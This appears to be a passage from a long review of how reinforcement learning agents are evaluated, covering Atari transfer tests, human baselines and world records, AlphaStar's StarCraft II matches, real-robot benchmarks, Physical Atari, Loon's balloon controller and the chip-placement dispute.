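| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

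In Freeway, stopping the traffic makes it trivial to cross the road, yet DQN never got the chicken across. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to rescue a baby kangaroo but can also score by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritized fighting over the rescue. In a version without monkeys, agents that had scored thousands of points earned almost nothing.

This is good evidence that the agents' skills are narrower than their scores suggest. It is weaker evidence for Blüml and colleagues' preferred explanation, that agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. In Pong, there is a specific wrong reason, and the variation removes it. In Breakout, the agents see in greyscale, so recolouring the paddle and ball changes their brightness, and the network may give poor outputs because the images are unlike any it has seen. A drop in score alone can't distinguish between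 these explanations.

The comparison with people also has limits. People could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' networks were fixed. Everyone played the original first, so some of the improvement may come from practice, and no group played the original twice as a control. People also started from low scores. In Pong, they lost by 15 points in the original and by 12 against the lazy opponent, so DQN at its worst was about as good as they were. IMPALA's score fell to 76 in the altered Breakout, but that is still more than seven times the human score. The study supports the claim that people adapt better, but not that they always play these variations better.

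### Fine-tuning and retraining

The agents in these tests were never trained to adapt. Training only on standard Pong doesn't favor tracking the ball over tracking the opponent's paddle, because both earn the same reward. The Atari benchmark was also meant to test whether one algorithm could learn many games separately, and an agent's failure in an altered Freeway doesn't show that the algorithm can't. It may be fairer to test how quickly the agent can learn the new version.

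In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) tested transfer across all 72 versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. They used Rainbow-IQN, a variant of Rainbow that replaces C51 with IQN. They first trained specialists on each version for 200 million steps. Then they took agents trained on the default games and tested them on the other versions, both unchanged and after *fine-tuning* (another 10 million steps of training on the new version). As a control, they trained new agents from scratch for 10 million steps.

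In most cases, the fine-tuned agents did better than both the unchanged agents and those trained from scratch. So the agents had learned something reusable, even where their policies did badly at first. Their recovery varied a lot, and in many versions they remained well below the specialists, which had 20 times as much training. In Freeway, agents trained from scratch also improved a lot in 10 million steps, so a good score after fine-tuning doesn't always mean the earlier training helped.

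The unchanged agents also did better than Farebrother and colleagues' results suggest. In some timed versions of Breakout, agents trained on the default game beat the specialists. Elsewhere they usually did worse, especially when a version combined several changes, because the effects of the changes weren't additive. The default game was often not the best starting point. For each version, Rusu and colleagues identified the three specialists from other versions that did best on it. Picking one of those three at random for each game gave a median of more than 40% of the specialist's score, with no further training.

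These figures are somewhat optimistic because Rusu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each version and reported the best three agents from each search, with only two seeds per setting. A typical fine-tuned agent would probably do worse. They also fine-tuned on the Atari console's own versions, so their results don't show how fast DQN would recover when HackAtari stops the cars.

Retraining an agent on a changed version of a game helps show whether the policy failed to transfer or the algorithm failed to learn. In Space Invaders with moving shields, the DQN policy from the default game scored 259, but DQN trained on that version scored 754, so the algorithm could learn the task and only the policy failed. In the hardest version of Freeway that Farebrother and colleagues tried, both scores were practically zero, so the algorithm itself failed, at least within 50 million frames.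 The distinction also matters when engineers move a policy to a different robot body, where they may be able to retrain.

A poor result on a changed game therefore doesn't show that an algorithm is worse than its rivals. Policy transfer may not matter to someone who wants to train a new agent for every task. It matters a great deal if an agent has to keep working when conditions change, and the score on the training game is a poor guide to whether it will. In HackAtari's Pong, for example, MDQN had the highest score in the original game but lost by 16 points in the variation.

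To compare algorithms on policy transfer, researchers have to train each one on the same set of variations and test it on versions it hasn't seen, as Cobbe and colleagues did with 500 levels of CoinRun. Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained only on the original games, so their results don't show how well the same algorithms would do if they trained on half of a game's variations and played the other half.

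## Comparisons with human players in Atari and StarCraft II

Atari papers often call an agent superhuman once its human-normalised score passes 100%, which is the score of one professional games tester. According to the 2015 *Nature* paper on DQN, the tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload.

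DQN had 38 days of play on each game, far more practice than the human tester had. Later agents also get more time in the test itself, usually up to 30 minutes. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that in games where agents never die, such as Atlantis, the extra time alone makes scores about six times as high as under a five-minute limit.

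Researchers disagree on what kind of player the tester represents. Toromanoff and colleagues label the scores a "beginner" baseline in one chart, while *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* treats them as the human average. The tester was clearly better than a casual player, though, scoring much higher on Breakout and Pong than the volunteers in Blüml and colleagues' study.

### Atari world records

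The best human players score far higher than the tester. Toromanoff and colleagues found world records for 58 games on the record-tracking website Twin Galaxies. On the usual human-normalised scale, the median record is about 4,400% and the mean is 99,300%, compared with roughly 200% and 800% for the original Rainbow.

They then rescaled the scores so that 100% equals the record, and proposed a stricter set of test rules called SABER. SABER uses sticky actions and all 18 joystick actions, and the agent gets no signal when it loses a life. A game can run for up to 100 hours, but it ends early if the agent goes five minutes without a reward.

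| Agent and test conditions | Median, as % of record | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, original published scores | 4.20% | 2 |
| Rainbow, stricter rules, 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 |
| Rainbow, SABER | 2.83% | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN, SABER | 3.13% | 4 |

The stricter rules lowered Rainbow's median by 1.59 points, nearly as much as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under equal conditions. Most of these scores come from a single run per game, though scores varied little across five runs on each of 14 games.

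An agent can be called "superhuman" for beating the human tester and still be far from the best humans. A typical human record is 44 times as far above random play as the tester's score, so an agent that gets 3% of the way from random play to the record is already 1.3 times as far above random play as the tester.

Some of the shortfall comes from how the agents learn. In Bowling, Rainbow-type agents avoid strikes and knock the pins down a few at a time, because reward clipping makes one big reward worth no more than one small one. In Bank Heist, the agent found a bonus that reappears whenever it changes level, and spent its games collecting it. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, but picking it up lets the player fly for longer. The agents didn't learn to pick up fuel and died early.

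*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* extends the list of human records to all 57 games and reports that the leading agents had left at least 35 of those records unbroken. Agent57's mean score was still 126% of the record, because very high scores on a few games raised the mean. It trained on 100 billion frames, equivalent to 52.7 years of continuous play.

Later agents needed much less play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes one that outscored the tester on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. The agent in *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) used 1 billion frames, a little over six months of play, and broke 24 world records, the most of any agent at the time. Its mean human-normalised score was 10,078%, which means that on average it was about 100 times as far above random play as the tester, but it missed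 the record on the other 33 games.

Counting broken records also has problems. Players set many of the records over several hours, but *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* stops agents after 30 minutes because in games such as Kangaroo they can go round in circles forever. Some agents may therefore miss a record only because they run out of time. Other games have a maximum score. In one table in *Agent57* (2020), all four agents average at least 999,997 points on Seaquest, and three average exactly 999,999, presumably the highest score the game can display. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the emulator subtracts a million points in Asterix when the score reaches a million, so a nearly perfect agent can get a lower published score than a weaker one.

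### Why StarCraft II looked harder

Researchers chose StarCraft II partly because programs had played it so badly. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2019), the paper on DeepMind's agent AlphaStar, that no earlier program had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player. Some of those programs could see the whole map at once and carry out tens of thousands of actions per minute.

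At each step, AlphaStar chooses a type of action, the units that will carry it out, a target, and when to observe the game next. These choices combine into about 10²⁶ possible actions, compared with at most 18 in Atari. Many of them have almost the same effect, so the agent has fewer distinct options than this number suggests. But a game involves thousands of such choices over about ten minutes, and the agent receives the result only at the end.

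Players also see enemy units only when their own units are close enough, so they have to send scouts and guess at the rest.

No single strategy beats all the others. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, an agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through these strategies without improving.

New strategies are hard to find by trial and error. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units becomes weaker at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build an air force and use it well.

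### How AlphaStar learned

Vinyals and colleagues trained the *Nature* version of AlphaStar in three stages:

1. **Imitation.** A neural network learned to predict players' actions from 971,000 recorded games by people in roughly the top 22%. It then trained further on 16,000 wins by much stronger players.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The network played games for a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It paid a penalty for drifting away from the imitation network, and sometimes earned extra reward for following the order in which a human player had put up buildings and units.
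3. **The league.** Agents trained against each other and against saved copies of earlier agents. The main agents tried to beat everyone. Other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, so that the main agents would learn to fix them.

The league gave its agents more games against the opponents they found hardest. If an agent beats an opponent with probability $x$, the league picks that opponent in proportion to

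$$(1 - x)^p$$

where $p$ controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Take $p = 2$ and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. It would then play about 1% of its games against the first, 28% against the second and 71% against the third.

The league trained 12 agents for 44 days, with four agents for each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg, which have different units and buildings). Each agent played 16,000 games at once. Training ended with one main agent for each race.

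### The matches

An earlier version of AlphaStar, trained for up to 14 days and only as Protoss, played two professionals in December 2018. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and, after another week of training, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. TLO normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss. All the games were on one map, and AlphaStar could see everything its units could see without moving a camera.

When DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, MaNa played one more game, live, and beat a new version of AlphaStar that had to move the camera as human players do. A reader of the news report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) suggested that 10–0 without the camera and 0–1 with it would be a fairer headline. But the camera version had trained for only seven days, and one game is very little evidence.

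For the *Nature* paper, AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on the European ladder, where the game's matchmaking system picked opponents from players who had agreed to take part. The final agents played 30 games with each race and earned ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three were in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of ranked players.

According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, AlphaStar was in the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players, which puts about 135 people above it. Vinyals and colleagues estimated TLO's rating at 6,334. Their formula for the chance that a player rated $r_1$ beats one rated $r_2$ is approximately

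$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{568}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. By this formula, AlphaStar would beat TLO in 46% of games as Protoss, 31% as Terran and 19% as Zerg. It reached the level of a strong professional with its best race, but it was not superhuman.

### Speed, precision and the camera

DeepMind concluded in *AlphaStar* (2019), its blog post announcing the first matches, that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking. AlphaStar had averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than its opponents MaNa (390) and TLO (678), and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

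Korzekwa (2019) checked the recordings to see what the actions were in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. In the second game against MaNa, MaNa's fastest five seconds averaged 615 actions per minute and AlphaStar's averaged 495. But MaNa peaked early in the game by switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar peaked in battle, when it was moving and aiming individual units.

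Korzekwa then looked at 15 games between professionals. In their fastest five seconds of combat, the players usually made 200 to 350 actions per minute, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar reached almost 500 in every game it won against MaNa, with no wasted clicks. Korzekwa concluded that speed had probably decided the matches but that this was hard to prove. The analysis depended on one person's judgement of which moments counted as combat, and Korzekwa was not an expert player.

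A player who commented on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* disagreed with it about what limits human players, arguing that they can click fast enough to control units one by one but can't decide that quickly what each unit should do. If so, giving the agent a realistic mouse would change little. Part of its advantage would come from thinking, though more from quick tactical calculation than from planning.

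In a second post, in October 2019, DeepMind explained that it had made AlphaStar use a camera in the ladder games and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. One of these actions can count as up to three on the game's own counter. AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute, depending on the race, and human players averaged 234 to 317. In the shared ladder recordings that Korzekwa checked, AlphaStar never exceeded 380 actions per minute, and its highest peak was outside combat. Vinyals and colleagues' fuller data include faster moments for AlphaStar, but human players' peaks were higher still.

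AlphaStar still differed from human players in some ways. It received a list of units and their properties instead of an image, could select its units anywhere on the map, and could see when an enemy unit would next be able to fire, which people have to estimate. TLO, who advised on the limits, judged that AlphaStar's control was excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically do. He also noticed that it could miss things when attacked in several places at once. TLO knew the game far better than most critics, but he was also a co-author of the paper.

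How much these advantages matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites Huang's argument that AlphaStar *should* exploit its speed if the goal is to develop methods for practical problems. This is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether AlphaStar plans better than MaNa.

### Playing the same agent again

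Professionals study their opponents and target their habits, but neither TLO nor MaNa could do this properly because DeepMind used a different agent in each of the 11 games. AlphaStar played anonymously on the ladder, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether people could learn to exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

Results from OpenAI Five, a similar agent for the team strategy game Dota 2, suggest that they might have. In 2019, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. Canaan and colleagues report that it won 99.4% of its games, but that one team beat it ten times in a row. A win rate against thousands of opponents, most of them unfamiliar with the agent, is little evidence of how it would do against a few who have found a weakness.

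MaNa did find one in the live game. Korzekwa describes it as an obvious failure by AlphaStar to manage its units sensibly, but thinks the camera and the shorter training probably contributed more to the loss. Ladder players later shared games in which AlphaStar blocked itself into its own base, crowded its army into a narrow passage, or kept following a plan that was clearly failing.

The LessWrong essay *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* describes a game in which AlphaStar walled in its new units with its own factories. Terran buildings can lift off and fly out of the way, but AlphaStar destroyed one of the factories, then started rebuilding it before the units had left.

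These games don't show how often such mistakes happened, since people tend to share the strangest games. Against opponents of every strength, AlphaStar won about as often as the rating formula predicts, and so did human players. In single games, at least, strong opponents didn't beat it more often than they would beat an equally rated person.

### Strategy and execution

The January matches can't show whether AlphaStar was a good strategist, because a player who wins every even battle doesn't need a clever plan. The ladder games are better evidence because AlphaStar's speed was limited. Reinforcement learning raised the average rating from 3,699 for the imitation network to about 6,050. The gain could have come from better plans, better control of units, or both, but not from being allowed to click faster, because the cap on actions stayed in place throughout.

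Vinyals and colleagues also ran smaller experiments with only Protoss on a single map. AlphaStar played significantly worse when they lowered the cap on actions, but it also played worse when they raised it. They suggest that the faster agents may have refined small manoeuvres instead of learning a variety of strategies.

A second set of these experiments measured how much AlphaStar depended on human games. The ratings are on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0:

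| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent scores 418. Reinforcement learning alone scored lower, although longer training might have helped. AlphaStar learned which plans were worth trying largely from people, and reinforcement learning made it much better at choosing among those plans and carrying them out.

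AlphaStar did more than copy human players. The mix of units it built changed during training, and the professional Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said its strategies and style were entirely its own. Its main agents also got better at beating 17 test strategies that the researchers had kept out of the league, though the opponents using those strategies were agents trained with similar methods.

Evidence that AlphaStar could adapt during a game is weaker. The LessWrong essay argues that AlphaStar had a few solid plans for each race and executed them very well, but seldom changed them in response to the opponent. Its Zerg, for example, relied on early attacks that were easy to stop if expected. Zerg did have the lowest rating of the three races, which fits this account but could have other causes. The recordings can't establish the essay's further claim that AlphaStar had no way to represent "if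 I do X, they could do Y". The network had a memory of everything it had observed in the game, and a failure to respond to scouting could also come from too little practice against the right opponents.

### From one game to other tasks

Canaan and colleagues warn against assuming that an agent that plays StarCraft II at Grandmaster level also has the abilities people can reasonably expect of a human Grandmaster, such as coping with a new map, learning a similar game quickly and understanding written instructions. They list seven ways in which a contest between a human and a machine can be unequal: perception, available actions, experience, knowledge of the game, computing power, emotions such as fear or fatigue, and common sense. They argue that only a system practically identical to a human could compete on fully equal terms, and that no win in a single game can establish human-level intelligence.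 They still consider such wins worthwhile, partly because later research often removes the machine's special advantages.

AlphaStar's abilities were narrow even within StarCraft II. It needed a separate network for each race. A few weeks before the ladder test, Blizzard changed the set of seven maps in use, and DeepMind had AlphaStar play only on the four it had trained on. This was fair, since human players can also leave out up to three maps, but nobody tested whether AlphaStar's policies transferred to a new map.

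DeepMind's StarCraft II result is better evidence about the training method than about how the agent compares with human players. It shows that imitation followed by training in a league of competing agents can produce a very strong player despite hidden information and a vast number of possible actions. DeepMind had almost a million human games to copy, a simulator it could run thousands of times in parallel, and a clear winner at the end of each game. Vinyals and colleagues say that the imitation stage works only where there are many human demonstrations. A task that lacks any of these would need a different method, or at least new evidence that this one still works.

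According to Korzekwa, AlphaStar's success could mean either that AI can plan far ahead, balance competing priorities and work out sound tactics, or that StarCraft II can be played well without doing much of this. A high rating is compatible with both interpretations. Games on the three maps that DeepMind left out would have helped distinguish between them, because an agent that plans should cope better with unfamiliar maps than one that has learned what works on four particular maps.

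## Robots and deployed systems

DeepMind could run thousands of StarCraft II games at once, and losing a game damaged nothing. An agent that learns on a robot arm gathers experience only in real time and can break the arm. Results from physical machines are therefore scarcer than game scores, but they are more direct evidence of whether an algorithm is useful outside a simulator.

### What simulators leave out

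Most benchmarks pause after each step and wait for the agent's next action. A robot that is tipping over keeps tipping while its network computes. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, listed nine difficulties that research benchmarks mostly leave out:

1. The agent has to learn on the live system from little data.
2. Sensors, motors and rewards lag, sometimes by unknown amounts.
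3. There may be a great many sensor readings and possible actions.
4. The agent must never, or only rarely, break certain limits, for example on temperature or force.
5. The agent can't observe everything that matters, such as wear in a motor, and the system changes over time.
6. The operator wants several things at once, or hasn't worked out exactly what to reward.
7. The agent has to choose each action in time.
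8. The agent may have to learn entirely from old logs.
9. Operators need to understand what the policy is doing.

A robot arm has nearly all of these problems. A recommender system has a different mix. It has perhaps millions of possible actions, and its users may not react until weeks later.

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built most of these difficulties into four simulated robot tasks based on the DeepMind Control Suite. They trained two leading algorithms, D4PG (a descendant of DDPG) and DMPO, with five seeds each. Delaying the agent's actions or observations by up to 20 steps lowered its scores. Delaying the reward did much less harm, and on most tasks scores fell significantly only when the delay approached 100 steps. Sensors that froze or dropped out hurt both algorithms, while adding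 meaningless extra readings made little difference on most tasks. Many policies trained on the normal robots failed completely when the researchers changed a limb length or the friction. Both algorithms also failed when several difficulties were combined, even in mild form.

Published scores usually describe the end of training, but on a real machine the early episodes have a cost too. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measure it with a version of regret:

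$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{R^*}\left(K R^* - \sum_{i=1}^{K} R_i\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of episodes before the agent settles at a good level, $R_i$ is its return in episode $i$, and $R^*$ is the average return of the best final policy found by any of the algorithms. Suppose the best policy averages 800 per episode and an agent averages 200 over its first 1,000 episodes. Its regret is 750, the same as if it had returned zero for 750 episodes and then matched the best policy. D4PG had lower regret than DMPO on all four tasks.

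They also tested a simple way to make an agent respect limits, which is to mix the two goals in the reward:

$$r = (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{limits}}$$

The second term counts the limits the robot stays within at each step. As $\alpha$ rose, the agents soon broke fewer limits, but too much weight on the limits quickly ruined their performance on the task. Engineers often put a separate safety program around a learned controller to block dangerous actions. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that an agent that gets no information about the limits may learn to rely on that program.

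All of these tests ran in a simulator, where the researchers chose each disturbance and its size. The tests can show that an algorithm is fragile, but a good result would not show that it is ready for a real robot.

### Four algorithms on three robots

*Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) notes that moving an arm's fingertip to a target, an easy reinforcement learning task in simulation, can be difficult on a real arm. Choices that a simulator user never has to make, such as the time between actions, can determine whether the agent learns at all.

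In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots*, Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018) ran the first large comparison on physical machines. They tested TRPO, PPO, DDPG and Soft Q-learning, a forerunner of SAC, on six tasks with an industrial arm (the UR5), a single motor and a hobby version of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The study took more than 450 runs and 950 hours of robot time.

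To check repeatability, researchers trained TRPO several times with the same seed on a robot arm, a motor and a robot vacuum. The learning curves stayed close together on the arm and the motor. On the task where the vacuum drives around a small arena, the runs drifted apart as small differences in the robot's position added up.

Hyperparameters often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Mahmood and colleagues tested 30 random combinations of settings for each algorithm on one arm task and one motor task. Each algorithm's results ranged from effective behaviour to no learning. TRPO was the least sensitive to its settings, and DDPG had the lowest median score on both tasks. The ranking of the settings differed between the two tasks, but settings that did well on one tended to do reasonably well on the other. The researchers then used each algorithm's best settings from the arm task on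 the remaining tasks. Soft Q-learning learned fastest on the arm and the motor, and TRPO's final performance was never far behind the best.

These results fit poorly with the simulator scores for the same code. The TRPO program was the most dependable of the four on the robots. It came from OpenAI Baselines, whose version had scored worst of three TRPO versions on HalfCheetah in Henderson and colleagues' tests. The DDPG program came from rllab, which had the weakest of three DDPG versions on HalfCheetah, so the code may explain some of DDPG's poor results on the robots.

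Hand-written control programs beat the learned policies overall, on some tasks by a large margin. The comparison was a little unfair on the motor tasks because the hand-written program could use more current than the agents. The learned policies were more competitive at docking the vacuum robot with its charging station, a task with no obvious hand-written solution.

Hardware problems also disrupted the experiments. Soft Q-learning explored so aggressively that it often overheated the motors and ended overnight runs. The vacuum robots' cables needed regular untangling, and one robot had two dead sensors, which surprisingly didn't seem to affect its learning.

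### The same arm in another laboratory

A year later, Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues in Denmark repeated part of this work on their own UR5 in *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019). They took the five best settings for TRPO and for PPO on the arm task and trained with each ten times, using 300 hours of robot time. They left out DDPG and Soft Q-learning because Mahmood and colleagues could not release their changes to that code for legal reasons.

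| Setting | TRPO, original run | TRPO, ten new runs (95% interval) | PPO, original run | PPO, ten new runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 136 (127–145) | 177 | 137 (117–158) |
| 2 | 139 | 140 (128–153) | 150 | 87 (58–115) |
| 3 | 131 | 112 (91–135) | 138 | 90 (64–118) |
| 4 | 123 | 98 (93–103) | 137 | 119 (108–130) |
| 5 | 123 | 107 (96–119) | 136 | 82 (63–104) |

Nine of the ten averages are lower than the original score. Across the five settings, PPO averaged 148 and TRPO 135 in the original runs, but in the new runs PPO averaged 103 and TRPO 119. Someone who chose between the two algorithms based on the first study's top scores could easily have chosen the wrong one.

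Lynnerup and colleagues tested whether a new result could match each original score, using six statistical curves for each setting. They report rejecting that possibility in 55 of 60 tests, though their table shows 54. All six exceptions are for one TRPO setting, so the tests rejected a match in nine of the ten settings.

That makes the original work look less reproducible than it is. Each original score came from a single run, but the test compares it with the spread of ten-run averages, which is only about a third as wide as the spread of single runs. Judging by the intervals in the table, nine of the ten original scores are within two standard deviations of the new average. The original scores also tend to be too high because they come from the top five of 30 settings that Mahmood and colleagues had tried once each. Lynnerup and colleagues similarly conclude that one run is not a representative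 sample, and they do not dismiss the original study as irreproducible.

Their own statistics also have a weakness. They excluded one PPO run as an outlier after it failed for unknown reasons, but the failure may have been a normal result for that setting.

Ten TRPO runs on the robot arm with the same seed should have been nearly identical. The first seven were, but the last three diverged, perhaps because of delayed sensor readings. The same ten runs in the manufacturer's simulator stayed close together. The arm's control software also lost its connection after every four runs. The team never found the cause and worked around the problem by restarting the controller after each run.

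### Physical Atari

Robot experiments and Atari experiments usually differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the physical world. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) at Keen Technologies keep the games the same but use a robot they built to play them. The robot plays ALE games by watching a screen and moving a physical joystick.

The set-up works as follows:

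1. A small computer runs the game at 60 frames per second on a five-inch display. It does not pause for the agent.
2. A webcam films the display. Printed-style square codes beside the game tell the agent whether it has just received a reward of −1, 0 or 1.
3. The agent, running on a desktop computer, picks one of the 18 joystick actions.
4. Three motors move an ordinary Atari joystick and press its button.

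The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after an image appears on the screen, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. This delay is similar to a human reaction time, and the game draws about ten frames during it. The agent makes 15 decisions per second, so it makes two more before its response to an image reaches the game. In ordinary ALE, the response is immediate.

The learning algorithm is related to DQN and uses a replay memory, a slowly updated second network and multi-step targets. Unlike DQN, it feeds the network a running summary of the agent's recent actions, which should help it account for actions that have been sent but haven't yet taken effect. At each step, it sends the action before training so that training doesn't add to the delay.

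Building a robot that lasted took several attempts. Plastic gears wore out and screws worked loose. Then the joystick wore out, because the motors jerked it more roughly than a person would. Javed and colleagues switched to metal gears, made the movements smoother, and added a "reflex" that briefly cuts a motor's power when the current gets too high. After that, the robots ran for weeks without a mechanical failure. The whole system costs less than $1,000.

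Javed and colleagues trained the agent on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo, using the same hyperparameters for every game. They trained it four or five times on each game, for five and a half hours each time. The runs took about 145 hours in total and needed no human help. The agent learned on all six games, and its results were consistent from run to run.

Five and a half hours is about 1.2 million frames, which is three times the Atari 100k budget and less than 1% of the standard long run. The published measure is the average reward per step since the start of training, so the results can't be compared directly with the usual Atari scores. They do show that techniques developed in a simulator that pauses for the agent transferred, after some redesign, to a game that runs in real time.

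Policy transfer was much less successful. Javed and colleagues trained agents for six hours on each game, then tested them on the robot they had trained on and on another of the same design with a different joystick. All six policies did worse on the other robot. The drop was largest in games that need precise timing. In Pong, the agent moved its paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball.

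Two copies of one robot differ far less than a simulator and a robot do, so this result casts doubt on the expectation that a policy trained in simulation will work unchanged on a real robot. However, these agents had trained on only one robot, without domain randomisation. The second joystick may also have been harder to use. Training agents on each robot and testing them on the other would separate these explanations.

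On two games, the researchers let the agent keep learning after the switch, and its performance improved. Some of that gain may come from the extra practice, which would have helped on the old robot too. Still, the improvement suggests that a robot that can keep learning needs a less exact match between training and use. The experiment tested only one algorithm, so it can't show whether the best algorithm in ordinary ALE is also the best on the robot. The platform would make that test possible, and Javed and colleagues propose using it to compare training in simulation, from human play and directly on the robot.

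### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon, a sister company of Google, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines to push them sideways, so they could stay near the people they served only by rising or sinking into winds blowing the right way. Each balloon's controller had wind measurements from its current position and along the path behind it, but relied on imperfect forecasts for everywhere else.

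*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how Loon and Google replaced StationSeeker, their hand-designed balloon controller, with a learned one. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped design StationSeeker. The new controller used distributional Q-learning, from the family of algorithms that includes C51. Marc Bellemare, who led the work on the Atari benchmark ALE, helped develop distributional Q-learning and also worked on the balloons. The project is one of the clearest cases of a method moving from Atari to a working machine.

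The agent learned to pilot stratospheric balloons from tens of millions of simulated flight hours. The researchers added random noise to the wind data to expose it to a range of possible conditions, according to Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020). A safety layer around the finished network kept the balloons from flying dangerously.

The first flight test, over Peru in July 2019, compared one balloon under the learned controller with a nearby one under StationSeeker. The balloon under the learned controller stayed closer to its target, but one balloon per controller is very little evidence. In a larger test over the Pacific, a later version of the controller, Perciatelli44, steered a group of balloons for 39 days with the aim of keeping them within 50 kilometres of a fixed point. It logged nearly 3,000 flight hours, an average of about three balloons in the air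 at a time. Loon had picked a location where StationSeeker was known to do very well, which made it harder for Perciatelli44 to do better.

Perciatelli44, the learned controller, kept its balloons in range more of the time than StationSeeker and used less power. StationSeeker's balloons tended to move quickly towards the target, overshoot and turn back, while Perciatelli44 let its balloons drift anywhere inside the 50-kilometre circle. Loon then put Perciatelli44 into normal service, and Candido reports improvements on almost every measure.

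This is unusually strong evidence of practical use, because the baseline was a working system that engineers had refined for years, and the test took place in the real stratosphere. But the test covered only one region and one season's weather. Winds that let a balloon hold its position last only for months at a time, even near the equator. Loon closed in 2021, so its fleet is no longer available for follow-up tests.

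*The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) turned the task into a public simulated benchmark, so other methods can be compared with Perciatelli44. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. It plans a route from the wind forecast and a simplified model of the balloon, and replans often as the forecast proves wrong. In simulation, with the same wind information, it kept the balloon in range up to 24% longer than Perciatelli44, but nobody has compared the two in real flights. The result suggests that reinforcement learning is not the best approach to the problem, even though it beat StationSeeker.

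### The dispute over chip placement

Google's other well-known deployment led to a long argument about baselines and training budgets. Engineers designing a chip have to decide where to place its large blocks of circuitry, called macros. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning agent could do this in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. Google used the method in designing a version of its TPU, a chip for AI calculations.

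The agent places macros on a grid. *A2Perf* (Uchendu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2025), which includes an open-source version of the task, cites an estimate of about 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible states for 1,000 clusters of components on 1,000 grid cells. During training, the agent's reward comes from quick estimates of wire length, crowding and density. Engineers really want qualities such as low power use and high speed, but checking these requires slow simulation with industrial tools. If a layout does well on the estimates but badly in the simulation, engineers have to adjust the estimates and train the agent again.

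Researchers led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego tried to reproduce Google's work. Google had published code, but parts of it were closed and the TPU designs were secret, so the group rebuilt the missing parts and used other chips. In 2023, the group reported that commercial software and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, usually did better than Google's agent.

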